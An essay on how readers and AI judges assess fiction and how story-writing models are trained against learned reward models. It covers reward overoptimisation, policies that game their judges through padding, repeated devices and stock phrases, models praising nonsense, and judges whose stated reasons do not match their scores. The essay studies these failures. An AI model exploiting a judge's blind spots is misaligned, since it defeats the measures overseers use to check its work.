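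Imitation needs a body of work to copy, and it offers no way to decide which of two new styles is better. The fine-tuned models worked from detailed accounts of what the real authors had written, so readers were mostly judging how well a passage carried out somebody else's plan. They compared the models' writing with a graduate student's imitation, written for $75, not with the author's own work. Nobody tested whether the models could sustain a style for a whole story.

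The results also suggest that writing can please experts without displeasing ordinary readers. Both groups chose the fine-tuned excerpts more often than the prompted ones, so ordinary readers, who had tolerated the clichés in the prompted prose, apparently did not need them. The change of authors could explain some of this, but when Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 30 authors, the share of all readers who preferred the machine's writing for quality was a median of 13 points higher with fine-tuning.

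### How a label changes the verdict

Readers may also respond to who they think wrote a text. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025) measured this using *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin took 30 exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose the version that better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

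One group of people saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels, so GPT-4's version appeared under Queneau's name. The models judged under the same three conditions. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

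The passages were identical in all three conditions. Swapping the labels raised the machine's share by 13.7 points among people and 34.3 points among the models, and all 13 models were more biased than the average person. The models' bias was about as large when Haverals and Martin changed the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so Queneau's fame does not explain it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions, and the bias was 25.8 points.

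The question was about matching a style, so the effect might be larger or smaller for enjoyment or literary merit. But anyone collecting preferences should hide who wrote each text, especially when an LLM judge supplies the labels. Hiding the author's name may not be enough with expert readers if they can recognise machine prose from its style.

### The Commonwealth prize dispute

In May 2026, a dispute broke out over the prose and authorship of a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which is for unpublished fiction from Commonwealth countries. According to The Free Press (2026), a team of readers and then a panel of five judges reduced 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners.

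The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", a story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir about a poor farmer who plans to kill his wife. In the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the Caribbean judge, Sharma Taylor, calls Nazir's language "sublime" and "precise yet richly evocative", and admires the economy of his imagery.

The magazine *Granta* published the winning stories online, and within a week readers on social media were claiming that AI had written Nazir's. One of them ran it through Pangram's detector, which flagged it as 100% AI-generated, according to Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026). The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) reports that the detector also flagged all of a story by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and part of one by Sharon Aruparayil of India. Nazir and Aruparayil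 denied the allegations. DeMicoli objected, in WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight*, that the software had also flagged material revised or added during editing.

*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), showed Nazir's story to the chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but added that a few passages did not fit the pattern. Rausing reached no conclusion and said that the chatbot's criticism might reflect bias.

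All of this is suspicion based on the finished text. Pangram's detector did not flag any human writing as AI-generated in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but the human writers there were on creative writing programmes in the United States, so the result does not show how often the detector is wrong about writers elsewhere. Kejera (2026) argues in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that such tools are unreliable and biased against people who speak non-standard English.

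The only formal finding comes from the foundation that runs the prize. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, by its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), describes a month-long investigation that did not use detection software. The foundation questioned all five winners about how they worked and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. The foundation was investigating its own prize, and outsiders can't check its conclusion from Farook's statement, which describes the evidence without reproducing it. But drafts and notes are better evidence about how somebody wrote a story than a score based on its style. *Granta* has stopped publishing the prize's winners.

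The way Nazir says he wrote the story may explain why his prose is so dense. In a video described in LiFO's *Το διήγημα που κατηγορήθηκε ότι γράφτηκε από AI*, a Greek report based on the *Guardian*'s coverage, he says he dictated the story to his phone and went through six or seven drafts. He could see only a few lines at a time, so he worked on each phrase separately.

Practised readers disagree about whether the story's prose is good, whoever wrote it. In *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, the writer Lincoln Michel (2026) examined some of its sentences a month before the foundation announced its finding. In one, a young woman "had the kind of walking that made benches become men." In another, a grove of trees releases its breath like the last stitch in a wound that has decided to close. Michel called such metaphors nonsensical. He was inclined to think a machine had written them,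 but noted that people write incoherent metaphors too, and blamed the award on low standards.

Taylor found precision in the same story, and Louise Doughty, the novelist who chaired the panel, called it "original, poetic and deeply moving". A reader quoted in KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* said it read like a parody of "MFA lit", the fiction associated with American creative writing degrees. That reader was criticising the taste of a literary school as much as a machine. The prize's judges and Michel would all count as expert labellers, but a reward model trained on the judges' labels would learn to score sentences like these highly, while one trained on Michel's would learn to penalise them.

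### Better judgement, or one taste among several

One argument for relying on experts is that they notice more. Like Hume's critics, they have practised and compared many works, and the writers who edited machine prose could point to the wrong phrase and replace it. Someone who likes a poem because it is easy to understand may have missed what makes a harder one good. Expert labels are also more useful for training if experts agree with each other more often than ordinary readers do, as they did in the study of imitated authors. On this view, ordinary readers' votes measure how easy a text is to enjoy, and a reward based on them will push a model towards kitsch.

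The opposing view is that experts have learned a particular taste. The 28 expert readers all came from American writing programmes, so their agreement may come from a shared education. The Commonwealth prize's judges and critics had less in common, and they did not agree. Barbour and colleagues support part of each position. They think readers can cultivate their sensibility, but they also say that judgement depends on social and institutional norms.

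Psychology offers another reason not to treat ordinary preferences as mistakes. Klinge and colleagues describe a theory, which Ortlieb helped to develop, that kitsch and challenging art meet different needs. According to the theory, people want familiar, easy works more when they feel vulnerable and are more open to difficult ones when they feel secure. If this is right, the same person could sincerely prefer Sam's story one evening and Tom's another.

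Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are better judges, because any group that trains together will tend to agree. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would find readers who missed a spoiled line in a good passage, show them the change and ask whether they now prefer the original. If they did, that would suggest experts are better judges of that kind of fault, even by the standards of ordinary readers. The test wouldn't show how to choose between two sound texts with different aims, where experts are less likely to agree.

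The choice of readers also depends on what the model is for. Ordinary readers' enjoyment is a reasonable reward for a model that writes light entertainment, but it is weak evidence that a model writes good literature. When ordinary readers were asked which text was better written, 57% of their answers favoured the prompted machine prose, so asking them about quality instead of enjoyment does not make them judge as experts do.

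## Training a story writer against a learned judge

Choosing the best of 20 revisions, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did, is a mild test of a reward model. In training, each update makes high-scoring stories more likely, and the updated policy writes the next batch. After a few hundred updates, the policy may be writing stories unlike any in the reward model's training data.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

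Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used one of InstructGPT's reward models in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

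The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. The gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how strongly further optimisation undoes the improvement. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If, to invent some values, α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing the best of 20 texts improves the gold score by 1.02. The improvement peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 texts and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. In this example, choosing among 20 gets most of the available benefit and stays well short of the decline. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because the policy can keep changing for as long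 as training lasts.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. One is ordinary error in the scores. If half the variation in a reward model's scores is random error, a story that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. The score overstates the story's quality, but the highest-scoring stories are still the best on average. The other cause, which must also be present for quality to fall, is that the reward model wrongly scores texts unlike its training data. For instance, it may have learned to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data, and continue to do so when answers are far too long.

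More comparisons and larger reward models delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Larger policies did not exploit the reward model any sooner. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. This fits Branwen's experience with folk tunes, where a stronger penalty delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The experiment used general requests and no human readers. It measured how far a reward model departs from its source of labels, so it would miss any fault in the labels. If readers had voted for kitsch, both scores could rise while the stories became more sentimental.

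### A judge trained on screenwriters' verdicts

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a story writer that Alibaba trained against a generative reward model. The writer continues a story, given character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what comes next. The reward model reads two continuations, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and then picks the better one.

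Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs, but gave only their verdicts. To supply reasons, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair in both orders and kept the analysis only if both of its verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed, and the team trained the judge on the retained analyses with supervised fine-tuning.

The team then trained the judge with GRPO on the pairs that had failed the filter. The judge wrote several assessments of each pair and received +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for one that did not. The team also added training pairs for which several commercial models all chose the same story in both orders. According to the paper's main text, screenwriters labeled the original set, but an appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, so we can't tell how much of the judge's taste comes from the screenwriters.

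The largest version of the judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 other pairs they had labelled. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and an ordinary reward model of the same size 54.1%. The standard error is about two points. The team built these pairs to differ in features such as dialogue and pacing, so two continuations by the same policy may be harder to tell apart.

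### Keeping the training stable

Li and colleagues also adjusted the size of the rewards to the model's certainty. They measured certainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it puts most of it on one. An output counted as uncertain if its entropy was above the batch median. These are the resulting rewards for the judge.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
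|---|---|---|
| Certain | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Uncertain | +1.5 | −1.0 |

The weighting was meant to correct confident mistakes strongly and to change little where the model already did well. But an uncertain output also gets a higher reward than a certain one, whether or not it is right, so the scheme encourages high entropy. Li and colleagues report that entropy rose during training and regard this as a sign of continued exploration. The weighting may therefore steady the training partly by discouraging the model from settling on one kind of output, which is useful but different from learning from mistakes.

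The story writer began as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on about 30 billion tokens of fiction and related text. The team then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Gemini and other models had generated an outline, a background and character profiles from each excerpt, and the story writer learned to produce the excerpt from these.

The last stage was GRPO, with the judge supplying the reward. The judge can only compare continuations, so the training program picked one of the policy's own at random as a reference. Each of the others received +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not, and the team applied the same weighting for certainty. The reward therefore depends on which reference was picked, and a mediocre continuation earns +1 against a poor reference but −1 against a good one.

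### What human readers preferred

Human annotators compared the finished story writer with three others on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The model trained with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These results are good evidence that a learned judge can improve fiction as well as rank it. The three opponents were not compared with each other, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate of how often each would have beaten the others. Leaving out ties, Gemini would have beaten the story writer as it was before reinforcement learning about 64% of the time. The version trained with the ordinary reward model would have beaten that starting point only about 56% of the time. Such a small gain is what one would expect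 from a reward model that agreed with screenwriters on 54.1% of pairs. To compare the judges more closely, the team trained another version with the ordinary reward model and the same weighting for certainty as the full system. The full system won 62.7% of comparisons with it.

The win over Gemini is weaker evidence of general ability, because the story writer had trained on thousands of examples in exactly this format and Gemini had only a prompt. The story writer also had fewer ways to exploit its judge than it would with an open request for a story, because the training excerpts were at most 2,000 characters long and an outline fixed the events.

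The published comparisons also cover only the finished model, so they can't show whether people would have preferred an earlier checkpoint. Annotators who read stories two at a time may miss a device that appears in most of the 300 stories.

### Comparing stories instead of marking them

Li and colleagues had to turn comparisons into rewards because their judge gave no scores. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons are better than scores. A score of eight out of ten is ambiguous when nothing fixes the scale, and a difficult prompt can lower the scores of every answer. Narreddi had switched from scores to comparisons for a similar reason. Wei and colleagues also believe that comparisons make it harder for a policy to earn reward by writing more.

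Wei and colleagues' judge first writes criteria for the request, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story or warmth and brevity for a greeting card, and then chooses between two texts. They report 80.7% agreement on LitBench. They describe this figure as agreement with commercial LLM judges, but compare it with results for agreement with readers' votes.

GRPO removes part of the difference between marks and comparisons. Because it scores each story against the group's average, a prompt that lowers all the marks by two points has no effect on training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which covers training on 1,000-word stories, uses this property. Its rubric-writing prompt specifies a rubric that helps a cheap grader match an expert grader's scores, and states that the two graders need to agree only on advantage, not on the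 marks themselves. Comparison may still have the benefit that a judge is more accurate when it sees both texts.

Neither method helps if every story in the group has the same fault, because GRPO rewards only differences within the group.

Comparing texts did not solve the length problem in *UniCreative* either. Wei and colleagues found that their policies drifted towards writing too much in short pieces and too little in long ones, so they added penalties to the reward. A text earns +2 if it beats another by the same policy and −2 if it loses. Penalties take off up to 5 points for a length outside the set limits, and 5 more for a long piece without an outline or a short piece with one. The outline penalty outweighs the judge's verdict, since a long story that wins without an outline scores −3, while one that loses with an outline scores −2.

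The reward directly trained the larger models to choose when to plan, although Wei and colleagues describe this ability as emergent. Their 8-billion-parameter model also improved from 73.7 to 80.8 out of 100 on the literature and art part of a writing benchmark. Another language model gave those scores, so they don't show whether readers would notice an improvement.

### Rewards written as lists

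The criteria in *UniCreative* are a step towards using a rubric as the reward, with a program adding up the judge's marks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives instructions for writing such rubrics. Each has 7 to 20 items, with weights from 5 for something essential down to 1 for an optional extra, and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. In the paper's medical example, the essential item is that the answer names the most sensitive scan for a stone in the ureter. A judge can check that almost as reliably as it can check arithmetic, but an item such as "the ending moves the reader" would still require it to assess the quality of the writing.

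*Writer-R1* (2026) applies the method to open-ended writing. A model writes a rubric for each request, and a judge gives each item a whole-number score and comments on strengths and possible improvements. The judge is instructed to act as a rigorous academic reviewer, which suits reports better than love poems.

Rubric rewards reached a released model in 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, describes a training system that uses automatic checks where they exist and a "self-critique rubric reward" elsewhere, so the model also learns from evaluating its own outputs. Kimi's announcement gives writing a research report as an example of a task with no automatic check. Self-assessment is inexpensive and works for any request, but for prose it risks rewarding the model's existing habits, as GPT-4o's preference for machine-written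 paragraphs suggests.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to rubrics in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas a reward model trained on preferences can learn qualities that nobody has managed to describe. Baldo and colleagues therefore keep the reward model as the main judge and write down only the faults it appears to encourage.

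### Writing penalties while the model trains

Baldo and colleagues, researchers at the health company Sword Health and in Lisbon, tested their method, Dynalize, on replies to counselling patients and on short stories. For the stories, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on prompts from LitBench. A LitBench reward model trained on Reddit votes scored the stories. At each step, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts.

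Every five steps, a second language model, GLM 5.2, looked for new flaws. It received 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, each with its score and a label showing whether it was above or below the average for its prompt. It was told to find flaws in the above-average stories, because training was about to make stories like those more common. It then wrote a title and a short description of the flaw it found, precise enough for a judge to check on a single story.

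A proposed penalty had to pass two tests. GLM 5.2 had to point to the flaw in stories for at least two different prompts, and a further check by a language model had to find that no existing penalty covered it. At most one new penalty could enter at a time. From then on, a smaller model checked every story against the whole list, and the reward became

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

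A penalty was dropped from the list when none of the stories checked at a step triggered it. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.5 means the reward model predicts that 62% of readers would prefer the higher-scoring story. A story with four of the listed faults therefore earns the same reward as a faultless one only if the reward model predicts, before penalties, that it would win 88% of comparisons between the two.

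Neither test asks whether readers dislike the supposed fault. The method relies on GLM 5.2 to know bad writing when it finds it.

### Fifteen faults in 200 steps

The story run accepted 15 different penalties, one of them twice. The table shows most of them in order.

| Step | Penalty | What the stories did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Circular pseudo-profound dialogue | Exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted each other |
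| 15 | Garbled fragments | Broke off into malformed words or stray Chinese characters |
| 25 | Excessive length | Ran well over 2,000 words, with added scenes and epilogues |
| 30 | Length with plot repetition | Repeated the same confrontation with new villains |
| 40 | Cosmic-scale power creep | Made a sheep the "world anchor" that prevents a continent's destruction |
| 45 | Excessive length, again | Continued past the natural ending, often beyond 2,500 words |
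| 50 | Sentimental epilogue | Restated the theme after the plot had ended |
| 55 | Dialogue as philosophical treatise | Had characters lecture each other at length |
| 90 | Echoed prompt line | Repeated a phrase from the prompt as a refrain |
| 95 | Immediate conversion | Had a villain or sceptic give in after one short speech |
| 135 | Hidden heroism | Revealed that a guilty act had secretly saved many lives |
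| 175 | Document artefacts | Inserted system logs and official records |
| 180 | Chain of revelations | Followed every explanation with another |

The early faults are easy to see, while many of the later ones concern plot. Several involve padding. Excessive length needed a second penalty at step 45 because the first was no longer on the list, so a fault can return once its penalty is gone.

When the same policy was trained on the reward model alone, without penalties, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt. The policy also writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these notes that named the forum r/WritingPrompts grew from 1% to 59%. Training changed this reasoning even though the reward model scores only the story.

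### Whether the stories improved

Baldo and colleagues tested both policies on EQ-Bench, a public benchmark for creative writing. Each version of a policy wrote 96 stories, and a language model scored them on 22 criteria, nine of which are faults. The table gives the scores out of 100. The "late" columns give averages over the last 50 steps.

| Training | Reward model's score, late | Benchmark, best | Benchmark, late | Benchmark, step 200 |
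|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The first row follows the pattern that Gao and colleagues described. The reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell 4.1 points from its peak. The policy in the first row scores 1.26 points higher than the second on the reward model, which corresponds to a prediction that 78% of readers would prefer its story, but the second policy scores higher on the benchmark.

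With penalties, the policy reached a higher peak and then lost 1.6 points, less than it lost without them. The penalties slowed the decline but did not clearly end it.

GLM 5.2 judged the benchmark and had also proposed the penalties, so some of the gain could come from removing what GLM 5.2 marks down. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models re-mark the counselling replies, and both also favoured the run with penalties. They did not do this for the stories, and no human readers compared them. The improvement is plausible, because few readers would want the stray characters or the third epilogue, but its size for a human reader is unknown.

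### Good writing, or writing without the listed faults

If patching led towards good writing, new faults should eventually run out. The story run did add penalties more slowly over time, with seven in the first 50 steps (counting the repeated one), five in the next 50, and two in each 50 after that. But the duplicate check rejects any penalty that resembles an existing one, so adding new ones gets harder as the list grows. The counselling run showed no lasting slowdown, with six penalties added in the first 50 steps and six in the last 50.

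Baldo and colleagues ran a more direct test by trying to repair the reward model itself. For counselling, they collected about 15,000 pairs in which a high-scoring reply without listed faults beat a reply with at least one, added them to the original 30,000 and retrained. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy still exploited it, mostly in different ways. Many of the original penalties had been for padding, while one of the new ones was for replies as short as "Night." Pairwise accuracy had not revealed either weakness.

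Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that more frequent repairs could help. If a team regularly replaces the reward model with one trained on fresh human feedback, and each replacement is as good as the last, the peak in the gold score moves further away in proportion to the number of replacements. This would allow more useful training, but the gold score would still eventually fall. The calculation also assumes new human judgments, whereas Baldo and colleagues built their new pairs from a language model's list of faults and the old reward model's scores.

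What counts as a fault is also a matter of taste. In "The Grand Inquisitor", a chapter of Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, one character delivers a very long philosophical speech, which a strict judge might penalise as a treatise in dialogue. Reddit's readers often voted for twists, and one of the penalties is for a kind of twist. The policy may have used these devices badly, as GLM 5.2 judged, and GLM 5.2 was instructed to keep each description narrow. But a fixed deduction also discourages good uses of these devices unless the judge can distinguish them from bad ones, and a judge that can do that would hardly need the list.

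The penalties also don't reward good writing. Once a story avoids them all, only the reward model's score distinguishes a dull story from a good one, and that model was trained on Reddit votes. On the present evidence, patching steers a policy away from faults that a language model can name and lets it train longer before quality declines. Any further improvement has to come from a better judge. Alibaba's results also suggest this, since human readers preferred stories from the policy whose judge agreed more often with screenwriters.

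## OpenAI's fiction model, GPT-5 and the praise of nonsense

Baldo and colleagues could watch their story-writing model develop bad writing habits because they had its reward, its stories and a record of every step. Outsiders studying a commercial model have only its prose and whatever the company chooses to explain. OpenAI presented a fiction model in March 2025 and advertised GPT-5's writing that August, but by January 2026 its chief executive was apologising for the prose of GPT-5.2.

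### A story about AI and grief

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the story, which came from an unreleased model he called good at creative writing. He said it was the first time something written by AI had really struck him. His prompt asked for a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief. Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making.

The narrator is a language model. A woman called Mila has lost a man called Kai, and she gives the narrator his old messages so that it can answer in his voice. Her visits become rarer and then stop. Meanwhile, engineers retrain the narrator, and it loses some of its associations but cannot tell which ones. It repeatedly interrupts the story to admit that it invented Mila and Kai to satisfy a prompt.

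The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the story and the argument that followed in *They Took MY Job?*, and felt that the story tried far too hard. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, called it the first moving meditation on grief he had read that wasn't by a human. He singled out the narrator's line about the engineers, "They don't tell you what they take." Another admirer, Rohit, compared the story to Haruki Murakami. He thought the paragraphs were as good as those in the best books but "unmoored", because a book sets such paragraphs in a larger world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, found only cliché and meaninglessness. When challenged to do better, he wrote his own story from the same prompt.

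Novelists disagreed as well. David Baddiel thought the story "genuinely clever" because it uses grief to undercut its own pretensions to humanity, while Tracy Chevalier thought a prompt for metafiction was bound to produce navel-gazing (both quoted in The Express Tribune). In *MFA vs. LLM*, Michel (2025) writes that he started the story, found it uninteresting and moved on, but a reader's email later persuaded him to look more closely.

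These reactions are a poor test of the model. Everyone knew a machine had written the story, and Haverals and Martin found that a label alone can shift judgments by several points. Altman also picked the story, and he didn't say in his post how many others the model wrote. If he chose it from fifty, for example, he did by hand what best-of-n sampling does with a reward model.

The episode is more informative about taste inside OpenAI. Roon, a pseudonymous employee, said he drove the company's creative writing project. He preferred the model's story to Yudkowsky's and admired the line in which the narrator calls itself "a democracy of ghosts". Vladimir Nabokov had used that phrase in the novel *Pnin* (1957). A reader who recognizes it may enjoy the allusion or consider it borrowed, but a rater who doesn't will probably credit the model with a new and striking image.

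### Phrases that work for half a second

The best-known analysis of this kind of prose is "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", a post by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist about fiction by DeepSeek's R1. Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, summarizes the post and builds a theory of taste on it, adding lines from OpenAI's story. Both models fill their prose with "eyeball kicks", a term Nostalgebraist borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that catch the reader's attention at once.

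In an example from R1, a jar of somebody's laughter shatters and the sound lies "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". In OpenAI's story, the narrator introduces "absence and latency like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". Each phrase creates a mood before the reader can ask what it describes. Latency is the delay before a computer responds, and it is hard to see how that resembles a character drinking tea.

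Such phrases are easy to produce with a formula. Another writer, Coagulopath, noticed that the models join something abstract to something concrete, and draw on 20 or 30 stock images such as echoes, whispers, voids and heartbeats.

Alexander thinks the recipe comes from preference training. In his view, raters with little training in literature rewarded phrases that sound literary for the half second before the reader realises they are empty. A model of limited ability under strong pressure to impress would learn a few simple tricks that work and use them everywhere. Alexander sees the same pressures in a Kenyan writer's account of school exams in English composition. Pupils with limited English memorised lists of "wow words" to use instead of plain ones like "walked", and examiners, whose English was often limited too, rewarded them for it.

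Even if striking phrases fooled raters only occasionally, training could make a model overuse them. Suppose that adding one such phrase to a passage raises the share of raters who choose it from 50% to 55%, a gap of only 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the reference model used a striking phrase in 10% of its sentences, the policy would use one in about 45%, provided that each additional phrase raised the reward by the same amount.

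This also fits Alexander's concession that many of the phrases are not bad in themselves. He thinks one line from OpenAI's story makes reasonable sense and grates only when something similar turns up every three sentences. A rater who reads only one short passage would hardly notice the repetition.

His account of the training is a guess, which he qualifies with "likely". It doesn't quite match DeepSeek's description of R1, in which an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than a hurried human rater, made the comparisons behind the helpfulness reward, though human ratings may have shaped that earlier model. OpenAI has not explained who or what rated its fiction model. Alexander notes that Altman mentioned the fiction model once and never again, so it isn't clear whether any of its training went into GPT-5.

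### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) claims progress in writing, coding and health, which it names as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. It calls GPT-5 the company's most capable writing collaborator yet, able to turn rough ideas into writing "with literary depth and rhythm". The improvements it mentions are free verse that flows naturally and unrhymed iambic pentameter, the ten-syllable line of most of Shakespeare's verse. OpenAI published test scores for coding and health, but for writing it showed samples from GPT-5 beside samples from GPT-4o and left readers to judge.

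Some early users agreed that the writing had improved. Palazzolo wrote in *GPT-5 Ushers In AI's 'Trough of Disillusionment'* that the model got better at creative writing as well as coding. In *GPT-5 It Just Does Stuff*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, was delighted by a paragraph GPT-5 wrote. The first words of its sentences spell "This is a Big Deal", each sentence is one word longer than the one before, and most words within a sentence start with the same letter. He also found the paragraph coherent and its style interesting.

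The paragraph shows impressive control, mostly over things that a few lines of code could check. Code can also check most of metre, and a model may well get much better at counting syllables without getting better at deciding what the line should say. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT-5's creative writing features to the test* tried five prompts, from poems to stories that had to convey an emotion without naming it, and found the results mixed.

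A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, blames a setting instead of the training. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. The user suspected that a high temperature made the reasoning version of GPT-5 write "light nonsense", and found that the chat version, with its temperature at zero, avoided most of the problem. This is one person's impression of two different models, so temperature may not explain the difference. But odd prose can come from how a company runs a model as well as from what it rewarded in training.

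### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked GPT models to judge prose. He published a first experiment in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, and then tested successive models up to GPT-5.4. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 report from the news agency AFP, describes the later tests.

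Heilig began with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He wrote increasingly far-fetched versions of them, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He then repeatedly asked the models to rate the results out of 10 for literary quality. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends with photons whispering prayers. The models rated it highly, and they consistently gave nonsense higher marks, even with reasoning switched on.

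Heilig's opening sentences have little literary quality, so a sensible judge could score a version with some atmosphere higher. The problem is that the scores stayed high even after the sentences had stopped meaning anything. AFP reports the direction of the effect but not the scores, and mentions no human ratings of the same sentences, so it is hard to tell how large the error is or how a person would have rated them. Heilig's study had not been peer reviewed.

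His nonsense resembles the prose that Nostalgebraist analysed. It includes a void and whispering, both on Coagulopath's list of stock images, and it pairs abstractions with physical verbs. GPT-5 also writes phrases of this type. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, it wrote of a whisper that embarrassed the chairs, and it did badly at finding expressions that don't fit their context.

*What is Good?* (2026) concluded that two reasoning models' ratings of texts, ranging from canonical literature to informal internet writing, depend much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary. If this holds in general, adding words like "eschaton" should not help much, which seems to contradict Heilig. But Heilig's extreme versions also change structure and voice. "Photons whispering prayers" is a fragment without a main verb, and it has an unmistakable voice even though it tells the reader nothing.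 The two studies also cover different ranges of text. The models' ratings may be reasonable for anything a person would normally write but fail on strings that nobody would, and a policy in training could exploit those failures.

The same paper found that the models' stated reasons did not always match how they scored. This may be why reasoning didn't stop the GPT models in Heilig's tests from praising nonsense. A judge can write a sensible paragraph about the imagery and rhythm of almost any sentence.

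Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked GPT to evaluate them. The additions sometimes improved the verdict and sometimes worsened it, which shows that the weakness is not limited to literary taste.

The experiment has become harder to repeat. After August, Heilig noticed that GPT had started to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that somebody at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. OpenAI may have done so, but he had published the phrases online, so a later model could also have been trained on them and on an explanation of their purpose. In either case, a good result on the old phrases would mean little, and a tester would need to write new ones each time.

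### Whether people would do better

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who had no part in the research, accepted that the effect could bypass a model's judgement. He was less sure that people are very different, because he thought almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots. He worried that somebody could exploit processes with little human oversight, such as the use of language models to review submissions to academic journals.

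Michel supplies some evidence for Shevlin's comparison. When he complained that the sentences in OpenAI's story were meaningless, a number of readers replied by asking who cares whether sentences mean anything. They conceded that the metaphors were mixed and the images made no sense, but they liked the story anyway. He also thought the Commonwealth prize story, which its judges admired, read much like OpenAI's. People can evidently enjoy this kind of prose, and some have a real preference for it, since they like it while recognizing its flaws.

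A model judge would cause more problems as a reward than human judges, even if people were just as easy to impress. Forty contractors have different weaknesses, some of which cancel out when their verdicts are pooled, but a single judge model applies the same weaknesses to every text it scores. It is also fast enough to score millions of attempts, so a policy has many more chances to find those weaknesses by trial and error.

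### From the ratings to the training

Heilig's tests support the claim that GPT models rate ornate nonsense highly. They don't support the further claims that OpenAI used such models to score prose during training and that GPT-5 learned to write what those models rate highly. Heilig warns that companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work, and AFP reports that in his tests the effect carried over from one version to the next. But if all the versions learned from similar text, they would share the bias without any of them having judged another.

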